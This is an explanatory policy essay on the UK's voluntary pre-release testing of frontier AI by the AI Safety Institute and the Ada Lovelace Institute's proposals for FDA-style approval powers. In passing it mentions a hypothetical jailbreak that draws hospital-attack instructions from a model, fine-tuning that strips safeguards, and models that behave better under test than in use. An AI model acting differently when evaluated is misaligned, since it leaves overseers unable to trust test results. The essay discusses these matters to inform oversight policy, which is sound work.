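# The Ada Lovelace Institute and the UK's voluntary testing of frontier AI

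## The voluntary testing deal made at Bletchley in 2023

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the part of the UK government that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The government founded it in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. At the summit, leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute ("Ada"), an independent research body in London that studies data and AI, has argued since then that testing on these terms cannot assure the public that a model is safe. Ada wants an Act of Parliament to give regulators the power to demand access to a model and to block its release. It also wants testing to cover societal harms such as discrimination, fraud and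 damage to public services, as well as threats to national security and the possible loss of human control over AI.

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that can be used to build many different products, such as GPT-4, which ran the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though experts disagree about which models qualify. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. It is voluntary if it happens only because the developer agrees.

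### AISI and Ada

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million of public money. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the Taskforce and stayed on as chair of AISI, and the Taskforce's researchers became the core of the new body. AISI's remit comes from the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. AISI has been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although *After the Summit* (2023), a commentary on the Bletchley summit, recorded some uncertainty about where in government it would sit.

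The founding paper gives AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government argued for a public tester because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. Tests for national-security risks also require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

The government gave AISI little authority. It wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and that its evaluations are not a pass/fail test. AISI's tests could therefore inform companies and ministers but not bind them. The government also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that safeguards work.

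The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with a commitment of £5 million, according to the foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute* page. The founding partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute says its mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society", and describes itself as independent of government, universities and the private sector.

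Ada was also a critic with some standing in Whitehall. *Regulating AI in the UK*, its July 2023 report, credited the government with adopting several of Ada's earlier recommendations, including new central functions to support regulators. AISI's founding paper lists Ada among the organisations whose work the new body would build on when it studied AI's effects on society. Ada was also one of the few civil society groups at the Bletchley summit.

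### What the companies and governments agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day all the countries present, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI. The testing agreement came on the second day from a smaller group that did not include China. Its text is *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement in which the UK Government, as chair, recorded the outcome of a session. The governments in the group were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK, together with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

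These participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of AI models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Developers remained responsible for designing and running their own safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that external evaluations happen before and after release, and planned to invest in the public capacity to carry them out. AISI was the UK's contribution, and its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

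The text limits each government's role to frontier models "developed within their countries", under local law. Eight of the ten companies were American and one, Mistral, was French. The tenth, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to Google. Another clause preserves governments' duty to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but it creates no right to inspect those models. So the UK depended on the goodwill of foreign firms for most of the models it wanted to test.

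The statement omits much of the information that would determine how useful a test is, and the founding paper provides only some of it.

| Question | Testing statement | AISI's founding paper |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The "next generation" of models, with no technical threshold | The most advanced systems, including open-source ones, and narrow systems with high potential for harm |
| When? | Before and after release; no minimum period for testing | Before and after release; no minimum period for testing |
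| How deep is the access? | No provision | The government "will seek" access for "unhindered" evaluations |
| Who sees the results? | Governments plan to share them with other countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so safely | AISI shares findings with companies, regulators, other countries and the public, as it judges appropriate |
| What follows a bad result? | No provision | AISI makes no release decisions; the government is developing processes for companies to respond |

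Developers decide whatever the texts don't specify. A company could offer AISI a few days with a finished product or several months with an early version, and either would fit what it had agreed to.

Ministers described the agreement in firmer terms than its text. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the UK's "privileged access". The same day, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The UK Government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, was otherwise full of praise, but it quoted a warning from Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, that voluntary commitments "will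 not be meaningful without more accountability".

Before the summit, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, though no law required them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the government's press release that the state's capacity to measure and monitor models was critical to managing their risks. Whether the companies had kept their side of the agreement came into dispute in 2024.

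### Why the government acted without a law

The testing agreement fitted a policy the government had set out seven months earlier in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The white paper proposed no new AI legislation and no new regulator. Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, would apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. At first the principles would have no statutory force, so a regulator could lawfully ignore them. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) quoted one sentence as the best summary of the policy: "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation."

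In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) applied the same thinking to frontier models. He agreed with his critics that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because the government had a presumption in favour of innovation and because it was hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. The government would first build the ability to understand the models.

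Sunak gave speed as a third reason at his closing press conference, quoted in the Guernsey Press' *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). Legislation takes time, he said, and "we need to move faster". He presented voluntary testing as a step towards law, saying that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary" and that they should rest on the evidence from AISI's testing.

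The argument from speed has force, because AISI hoped to test models due in 2024 and a bill introduced in November 2023 would have had little chance of coming into effect in time. An early statute might also have written into law test methods that the government itself described as immature. The position was weaker in that Sunak did not say what evidence would justify legislation, or by when AISI should have gathered it. Five days later the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, contained no AI bill, despite what Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) described as continued pressure from a House of Commons committee.

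The CBI (2023), the main British employers' organisation, praised the decision not to rush, but also asked for "immediate effective governance" to accompany the work on frontier models. Britain was not alone in its caution. Cooley noted reports that France, Germany and Italy were urging the EU to regulate foundation models through mandatory self-regulation. Lloyd (2023), in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, reported that the Labour opposition, by contrast, promised to make companies notify the government before training models above a certain capability threshold and carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

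### Ada's position before and just after the summit

Ada was initially open to voluntary testing. *Regulating AI in the UK* welcomed the three companies' promises of early access and proposed that the Taskforce develop its own evaluations. Some would test the underlying foundation model, for example for false or toxic output, and others would test products built on the model for a particular setting, such as medical diagnosis. Ada also accepted that reporting requirements for developers could start as voluntary or contractual, provided that they became mandatory "in time". Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, access to training data and the results of in-house audits. The requirements would apply to all powerful foundation models available in the UK, not only "frontier" ones, because Ada thought that category was too hard to define and too likely to shift.

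The report also called for legislation on foundation models as soon as possible. Ada and the Alan Turing Institute had surveyed a nationally representative sample of the British public, and 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations guiding the use of AI would make them more comfortable with it.

Ada deliberately defined "AI safety" broadly, as keeping people and society safe from the range of harms that AI systems cause today. It sorted these into accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the effect of mass misinformation on democratic institutions, and harms in the production of AI, such as poor labour practices. Ada argued that the remedies for both present harms and speculative catastrophes, which critics of the summit often contrasted, depend on regulators being able to look "upstream" at the companies that develop the models.

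In October 2023, in the week of the summit, Ada's *Mission critical* compared how Britain regulates other technologies on which people's safety depends: medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications. It found that every one of these regimes rests on statute, and that the state does not treat voluntary adherence to agreed standards as sufficient in any of them. Ada would develop the example of medicines furthest. A drug developer must pass approval gates, points at which a product can go no further until a regulator accepts the evidence of its safety. Ada also wanted some AI developers to face duties of post-market monitoring, that is, to track, report and correct a product's harms after release.

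The briefing compared the Taskforce's resources with those of established regulators. The Civil Aviation Authority spent about £140 million in 2022 and employed some 1,270 people; the medicines regulator spent about £120 million and employed nearly 1,200. The Taskforce had a single payment of £100 million for 18 months. AISI's founding paper partly addressed this gap by promising annual funding. The comparison was also inexact, since those regulators license and inspect whole industries while the Taskforce was a research team. Ada cautioned that AI has no perfect analogue and that it was not judging how well the measures in its examples worked. The examples do undercut the claim that novelty alone is a reason to wait, because governments already regulate complex technologies under uncertainty, but this does not establish that approval on the model of medicines would suit a product with thousands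 of uses.

Ada also said that any new research body should be politically independent, like the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government but answers to Parliament. It added that the body should never become a "substitute for robust regulation". AISI did not meet the first condition because it was inside a government department, and whether it met the second depended on what ministers did next.

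Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at Ada, disputed the government's argument that AI was not yet understood well enough to regulate. "We do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI," he said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, pointing to more than a decade of research on its effects. He wanted detailed public commitments from industry in the interim, but called such measures "sticking plasters" and asked governments to publish roadmaps to regulation. He and Sunak were partly talking about different things. The research Birtwistle had in mind documents harms such as discrimination by systems already in use, while Sunak was mainly uncertain about what the next models would be able to do.

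Ada took a firmer position in the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a joint text with eleven other organisations and individual experts. Despite its title, the communique dates from 1 November, the day before the testing agreement, so it responds to the framing of the summit, not to the agreement. It called for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures", including laws to require independent testing at every stage of development and use. It used Sunak's image of companies marking their own homework, but concluded that regulators and researchers should set the terms on which independent evaluators get access.

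The two sides disagreed less about the scope of testing than their later quarrel might suggest. AISI's founding paper defines AI safety to include physical, psychological, social and economic harms. It names four priorities for evaluation: capabilities that could help malicious users, societal impacts, the security of systems and their safeguards, and loss of control. Under societal impacts it lists discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy, and it says AISI might study some of these after release, using usage data and incident reports. Neither side denied that societal harms belonged in the work, but it remained open how much of AISI's effort they would receive and whether laboratory tests of a model could reveal them. Ada doubted that laboratory tests could. *Mission critical* says many of the risks come from how a particular system performs where people use it,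 and the communiqué asked for AI systems to be examined in those settings.

Ada had by now made a general case for statutory powers, but it had not yet said at which points in a model's development a regulator should be able to stop it, or on what evidence. Its report *Safe before sale* took up those questions in December 2023.

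## What Ada proposed instead: approval before release, December 2023

Ada's *Safe before sale* (2023) is a discussion paper on whether governments could regulate foundation models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates high-risk medical devices. Merlin Stein, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, who led Ada's work on EU policy, wrote the paper. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had already asked the US Senate for an FDA-style safety review in May 2023. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported a similar call from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, in October 2026.

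Stein and Dunlop thought nobody had examined in detail how such a review would apply to a general-purpose model. They read the literature and held 20 interviews, six of them with experts on regulating medical software and three with leading AI companies. They acknowledged that many interviewees might strongly favour the FDA model, so the interviews are better evidence of how the FDA works than of how many experts would support copying its model.

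### How the FDA approves a medical device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices are those that could cause severe harm, and companies may not sell them until the agency approves them. Software can count as a medical device, though only about 2% of medical software falls into Class III. Stein and Dunlop explained the process with an invented Class III product, software that finds a suitable vein and guides a robotic arm to take a patient's blood.

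The FDA gets involved while the developer is still designing the product. The developer works out the product's risk class and can ask the FDA what research will be required. The developer also records its data, algorithms and tests in a quality management system, which FDA inspectors can check later. New drugs then go through animal tests, but software like the blood-taking program usually does not.

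Before testing the product on people, the developer writes a trial protocol that sets the endpoints, the results that will count as evidence of safety and benefit. An ethics board reviews the protocol and the FDA has to approve it, so the developer cannot pick a flattering measure of success once the results are in. An independent contractor then runs the trial. In the example, 15 clinics each try the software on 50 patients, and the developer hopes to show 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times.

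The developer submits the results to the FDA, along with a review of risks and benefits, a statement of intended uses and a plan for future software changes. FDA staff examine the file and may inspect the company's records and premises. They can also refer difficult questions to an advisory committee, which may include scientists, patients, consumer groups and industry. The FDA then either approves the product or refuses and asks for more evidence. This is the last approval gate before sale, and an earlier one comes before human trials. A gate works best once tests can detect a risk but before the product has spread it.

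Monitoring continues after the sale. In the example, the FDA reviews 1% of patient data every six months, inspects the company's internal emails after a reported accident, and can issue a recall. The developer may make the software changes in its agreed plan without returning for approval, but it needs a new approval for a new use.

At each gate, the company has to show that its device is safe and effective or keep it off the market. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the authors that companies therefore have an interest in educating the agency about their technology.

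### From medical devices to foundation models

Stein and Dunlop argued that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, potentially as dangerous, and reach far more people. They also noted that experts broadly agree on where a device's risks arise and how they reach patients, but have no such agreement about foundation models. Racist output, for instance, may come from the training data, how the developer cleaned it, or what users ask for. The paper therefore proposes checks all along the supply chain.

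The earliest check would come before training, when developers would give notice of large training runs, as Ada had already called for in July 2023, much as device makers consult the FDA before trials. Developers would also document their data and the capabilities they expected. A register of advanced chips would help the regulator spot undeclared runs.

The main approval gate would come just before a developer made a model widely available. The developer would submit its own test results and a third-party audit. It might also submit results from a sandbox, a small release in real conditions under the regulator's supervision. The regulator would then approve or refuse the wider release. Ada accepted that no agreed tests or pass marks existed in 2023, so the regulator would at first require openness and exploratory evidence, then set firmer thresholds through binding guidance as methods improved.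 In the meantime, developers could limit access to a small group such as vetted researchers.

Ada proposed approval before release in reply to ministers who wanted to learn from voluntary tests before they legislated. Ada expected a regulator to learn faster if companies needed its approval before they could sell their products.

The regulator would have a legal right to access, whereas AISI relied on the companies' consent. It could inspect premises and require a developer to produce new evidence, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Outside auditors and civil society groups would also get access, in tiers that protected trade secrets and reduced the risk of leaks. Ada argued that audits by governments or accredited third parties are consistently better than those by the company itself or by an auditor it hires. Most of the studies it cited concern financial auditing,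 where auditors check accounts against settled rules. These studies are good evidence for using independent auditors, but they cannot show how much an independent auditor would find in an AI model.

Products built on an approved model would need further approval only for use in high-risk settings. For example, an energy company that wanted to use the model in a critical energy system would need approval from the energy regulator, which could rely in part on the earlier review. The company would also have to assess the likely effects on society. The FDA has a comparable rule for off-the-shelf software in critical devices.

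Developers would list the changes they expected, and a substantial change outside the list would trigger a new audit or adversarial testing. Developers would also report incidents, including near misses, and offer users an easy way to complain. If a model caused harm, its developer would have to restrict, suspend or retire it.

Ada wanted the regulator to have a budget comparable to those of aviation or nuclear regulators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90 million and 700 staff. Compulsory fees on larger developers would cover part of the cost, just as fees cover about half of the FDA's budget of roughly $8 billion. The paper's 16 recommendations also include clearer rules on legal liability and, possibly, an ombudsman for people whom AI has harmed. Ada left open whether this required a new agency; it would propose a regulator in 2026.

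### A serious flaw a week before launch

Suppose a developer has finished a model and announced a launch date. A week before launch, an outside tester finds that a short series of prompts gets past the model's safeguards and produces working instructions for attacking hospital computer networks.

| Who | Under the Bletchley agreement | Under Ada's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | May fix the flaw, postpone the launch or go ahead | May not launch without approval, and has to satisfy the regulator that the model is safe |
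| Outside tester | AISI, if the developer gave it access, may report the flaw to the company | An accredited auditor includes the flaw in the evidence for the regulator |
| Public authority | AISI may warn ministers, other governments or the public, but cannot delay the launch | The regulator may refuse approval, demand more tests, consult experts or allow a limited release |
| Company planning a high-risk product on the model | Follows whatever rules its own sector already has | Also needs its sector regulator to approve the use |
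| Everyone, if the flaw comes to light after launch | The developer decides whether to withdraw the model | The regulator may investigate, and the developer has a duty to restrict or withdraw the model |

A responsible developer would probably fix this flaw under either system. The voluntary route might be quicker, because AISI can talk to the company's engineers the same day without opening a formal procedure, and a company that invited the test has a reputation to protect. The systems differ when the developer thinks the tester is exaggerating or fears that a rival will launch first. Under the voluntary one, AISI can then only persuade the developer or go public, and going public could alert attackers to the flaw and damage relations with the developer before the next model. In 2024 Ada asked for AISI to have the power to block a release.

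Ada left some of the hardest decisions to lawmakers, including how serious a flaw must be to justify refusal, how quickly the regulator must decide and how a developer could appeal. A slow regulator would keep a useful product from the public. A British refusal would not stop the developer from launching in the United States, where an attacker could use the same model against a British hospital.

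### How far the comparison holds

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) came out of the US research group's workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. When asked whether the world needs an FDA for AI, many participants answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." AI Now took no position on a new agency, but it thought FDA-style review suits specific applications much better than foundation models. A reviewer can check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but can't list all the harms to test for in a general model, because nobody knows all its uses in advance. AI Now wanted mandatory documentation, at a minimum, for the underlying models, and suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, might be a better guide.

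Ada agreed about applications, so it proposed a second gate for high-risk uses. But it thought downstream companies would catch risks too late, because a fault in the model could already have spread to many products. Which of them is right depends on the harm. Discrimination in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the system, so a review of the application is the natural place to catch it. The attacker in the hospital example needs only access to the model, not an approved application, so a check on applications would miss the danger.

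The FDA also judges a drug's benefits, which would be harder to do for a foundation model. It may approve a drug with severe side effects if the drug does enough good for a particular group of patients with a particular problem, but a foundation model has no such group or problem. AI Now pointed out that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific claims that a regulator could test. Ada's main gate would require evidence of safety and "market readiness", but the paper gives no method for measuring a general model's benefits. A regulator could therefore have a list of possible harms but no definite benefits to weigh against them.

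In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what this kind of regulation needs in order to work. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist whose history of the FDA was one of Ada's sources. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers, and they behave well because they will need approval for their next product too.

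For approval before release to work, the regulator has to know which products and firms it is regulating, have tests that measure the risks, be able to see whether firms are developing and testing products, and stop firms that evade the rules. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI fits these conditions poorly in several respects.

A drug is a fixed molecule, but customers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to other software, so it is hard to say when the result becomes a new product. Ada's list of foreseeable changes would handle a developer's own updates reasonably well, but it would do less about strangers who modify a model they have downloaded. Even deciding which models to review is difficult. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US government had nearly finished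 a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, but it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model.

Requiring approval just before release may also be too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and run it, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether developers should need approval for large training runs, while Ada proposed only that developers give notice of them.

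Carpenter and Ezell consider measurement perhaps the most important problem. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, US stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. These problems weaken voluntary testing as much as compulsory testing, since both rely on the same methods. But a mistaken pass could do more damage under Ada's scheme, because the public would take official approval as a sign that the model was safe.

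Monitoring after release is supposed to catch problems that approval misses, but the FDA's record is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008: five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. AI Now likewise found that the agency's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. Ada was unsure whether recalling a foundation model was feasible. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. So a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it has no comparable way to recover copies that other people have downloaded.

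The FDA is also weak on many of the societal harms that Ada most wanted testing to cover. Stein and Dunlop acknowledged that the agency concentrates on risks to life and can miss discrimination. They gave the example of medical software that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it relied on past spending on their care. They proposed adding impact assessments, public monitoring and rights to complain, none of which is central to the FDA's method.

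Another objection is that the cost of approval favours large companies, since a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. Ada suggested lower fees and practical help for small firms, as at the European Medicines Agency, where the approval rate for small and medium-sized applicants rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020. The figures are encouraging, but they do not show how much of the rise was due to the help, or whether an AI start-up could afford an audit. Carpenter and Ezell suspect, however, that approval regulation works best in an industry with only a few large firms, which is the kind of industry critics fear it would create.

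Both Ada and AI Now worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ada reported that about a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had had conflicts of interest over five years. It wanted more independent experts, a voice for the public and strict European-style rules on experts' financial interests. Ada also saw compulsory fees as protection against political interference, but AI Now objected that the FDA negotiates its fees with the companies that pay them and then has to account to them for how it spends the money. Fixing the fees by law would remove the negotiation, though the regulator would still depend on the industry for income. A body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American brokerage industry polices itself under government supervision, would carry a greater risk of capture. The Council on Foreign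 Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discussed this alternative in July 2026.

Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions for approval regulation of AI might not exist yet, but that governments could create them by starting with lighter rules and learning from the results. The FDA developed this way. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave the government no veto over new medicines, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Some American states have now begun with lighter rules for AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

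That history gives some support to the British government's preference for learning first, although even the lighter American rules are law. Ada read the same history as a warning, because Congress required safety review before sale only in 1938, a year after a medicine containing an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell also warned that if the worst risks of AI materialise, it may be impossible to recover and learn from them.

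## The dispute over access and over what tests can show, 2024

### The reports of April 2024

In December 2023 Michelle Donelan told a House of Commons committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament, and pointed to the "landmark agreement" on testing before release. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. By then AISI had begun testing models already on sale and had access to some unreleased ones, including Google's Gemini Ultra.

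On 18 April the news site Politico reported that the agreement was faltering. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in a newsletter summary of the report that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had just launched Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available model, without giving AISI any time to test it first.

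Anthropic did not deny this. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said the company was working with AISI on how to do it. The newsletter summed up Meta's position as being that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico more mildly that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute. Unnamed people at the companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and delays to launches. The newsletter includes no reply from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

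Ian Hogarth gave a more positive account a month later in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He wrote that AISI had tested a frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but he did not name the model or the companies. A single completed test is consistent with Politico's account, although AISI could have had others under way that it could not disclose.

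The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, said that the reported lack of access would, "if true", undermine AISI's mission. The MPs asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, to say whether any developer had declined to make changes, and to name any developer that had refused access. A general election followed, and the committee did not publish the *Government Response* (2025) until the following January.

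It is harder to say whether anyone had broken a promise, because the Bletchley text did not specify which models would be tested, how much access testers would get or how long tests would last. When readers challenged the newsletter on this point, its author replied that the companies had probably violated the spirit of an informal agreement, since none had denied its existence when Politico asked, but had not broken any specific written commitment.

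Ada was less cautious. In *Safety first?*, an article published on 17 May 2024, it stated as fact that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI had requested. Ada's list of companies that had promised access included Microsoft but not Meta, so it did not match the four in Politico's report. By July Ada wrote only that press reports suggested AISI had faced difficulties. It added that Anthropic had since reportedly shared a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AISI before release.

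Some of the companies' complaints also apply to compulsory testing, which can leak secrets or delay a launch too. Clegg's objection to separate demands from each country would grow stronger if each country passed its own law. But the request for clarity about deadlines and consequences favours compulsory testing, because a statute could set both.

### Ada's demand for legal powers

*Safety first?* appeared just before governments met in Seoul for the summit that followed Bletchley. In it, Ada complained that some companies had not cooperated and that the others offered little access. According to Ada, testers who did get access could usually only send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. They could not examine the training data. Ada argued that this made it hard to judge whether a model had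 unforeseen dangerous abilities, or whether the developer could have done more to reduce them during pre-training, the first and main phase of training.

Ada's larger complaint was that AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to it. Ada compared this to testing a new drug against standards the drug company had written itself, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

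That conclusion is too strong. A test can lead a developer to repair a weak safeguard, or alert ministers to a danger, even if nobody has the power to stop the launch. Ada also gave no example of a company releasing a model over AISI's objection. Its case for the power to stop a launch rests on a judgement that a company worried about its rivals will eventually release a model despite an unwelcome test result if the law allows it. That is plausible, but AISI's first six months could neither confirm nor refute it.

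Ada wanted Parliament to let AISI and other regulators demand access to models, their training data and their documentation, including information about energy, water and labour practices. The UK could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, though Ada also wanted it to coordinate with the United States and the EU. AISI and the other regulators would also be able to block unsafe models and products or remove them from the market. Ada gave the example of blocking voice-cloning software, which fraudsters were already using.

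Under Ada's proposals, AISI would also work with sector regulators to test products where people use them. Ada thought this was the most important change and the one furthest from AISI's existing practice. It suggested starting with AI tools that the government was trying out itself, such as Red Box, an assistant for civil servants. Established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year, and Ada expected one for AI to cost more, perhaps funded by fees or levies on the industry. The government had announced £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called "clearly insufficient".

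### What a test can show

Ada published the research behind the article in July 2024 as *Under the radar?* Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew reviewed the literature on testing foundation models and interviewed 16 people. Four worked for companies that develop the models, four for independent testing organisations, and eight in academia and civil society. A sample this small can identify problems but cannot show how common they are. The interviews ended by April, before AISI had published any results, so they are evidence about testing in general and only indirectly about AISI.

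The study covers two common methods. In benchmarking, testers ask a model a standard set of questions and compare its score with those of other models. In red teaming, people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Both are open to manipulation. If the benchmark questions are in the training data, the model's score can overstate its ability. This can happen by accident, and published research has documented it. A developer can also choose tests or testers likely to give a flattering result.

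AISI keeps its questions secret, which is the obvious defence. In October 2024 its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also asked companies to guarantee that they would not log AISI's tests. Ada recommended secrecy for some tests too, but recognised that it reduces public accountability because outsiders cannot check a test they cannot see.

A company may also test one version of a model and sell another. Customers can fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, and experiments have shown that this can strip out its safeguards. Ada warned in May that this left AISI open to "bait-and-switch". AISI largely accepted the problem and wrote that a better system would test again whenever a developer made a major update or gave a model new tools such as web search. But AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, early versions that resemble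 the final product. This would give testers more time but widen the gap between what they test and what the public uses. AISI said that how similar the two must be was an open scientific problem.

Ada's most basic objection was that safety depends on the setting. A chatbot that gives sound general advice may still be dangerous in a mental health service, where the users are more vulnerable. The study cites an experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues which found prejudice in how language models responded to a dialect. Tests for openly racist statements can miss this form of racism. Jones and his colleagues found that most existing safety and ethics tests dealt with text, and that many of those looked for bias. They found very few direct tests of whether people trust a model too much, and none designed to measure how far a model could help with surveillance or censorship. Twelve of the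 16 interviewees said that testers seldom involve the people a system is likely to affect.

AISI largely agreed on this point. Hogarth wrote in May that "many of the risks from AI won't be inherent to the model" but would come from its use in a given context, and he announced a programme on society's resilience to them. AISI also ran some studies comparing how well people did a task with an AI model and with existing tools such as a search engine. These studies are closer to real use than a list of questions is, but AISI said they took too long to cover every risk.

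AISI and Ada differed more over priorities. *Early lessons* says that AISI concentrated on risks with the greatest potential for harm and on fields such as national security where government had special expertise. It lists manipulation, unsafe advice, criminal misuse and social destabilisation as examples of societal impacts, but does not mention discrimination, which AISI's founding paper had included. A small team has a good argument for specialising in threats that nobody else has the secret knowledge to test. But specialising in this way leaves discrimination to sector regulators, which is why Ada cared so much about their powers and budgets.

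The study has less evidence on how companies respond to bad results. One interviewee, from an AI developer, said some companies practised "wilful ignorance", avoiding tests so that nobody could later hold them responsible for a known flaw. But many interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to test it and add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy linking test results to decisions about development and release. Some interviewees hoped these policies would make companies more careful, while others doubted that a company would ever halt a project because of one.

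Thirteen of the 16 interviewees agreed that a test can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove it safe. AISI held the same view, and wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a model. It therefore wanted to improve the tests with the companies' help. Ada also wanted better tests, but it wanted regulators to have the power to act on the results as well.

This put Ada in an awkward position. Two months earlier it had said that testing meant little without approval powers, and now it was saying that existing tests were least ready to be used for approval. Its study ranked three uses of tests by how workable they were in 2024, with gathering evidence for policy first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing, in which a model must pass tests before release, last.

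The two positions are easier to reconcile if the regulator uses tests mainly to refuse approval. A bad result can justify delaying a launch even if a good one proves little, and the approval process Ada proposed in 2023 would also draw on audits and small trial releases. But tests produce false alarms too, so a regulator that relied on them would sometimes keep a harmless product from the public. Compulsory tests would also give companies a stronger motive to cheat. The study cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software designed to fool legally required emissions tests. Six interviewees doubted that anyone could define meaningful tests and pass marks outside narrow uses. Three, including one of those six, thought it possible with enough research.

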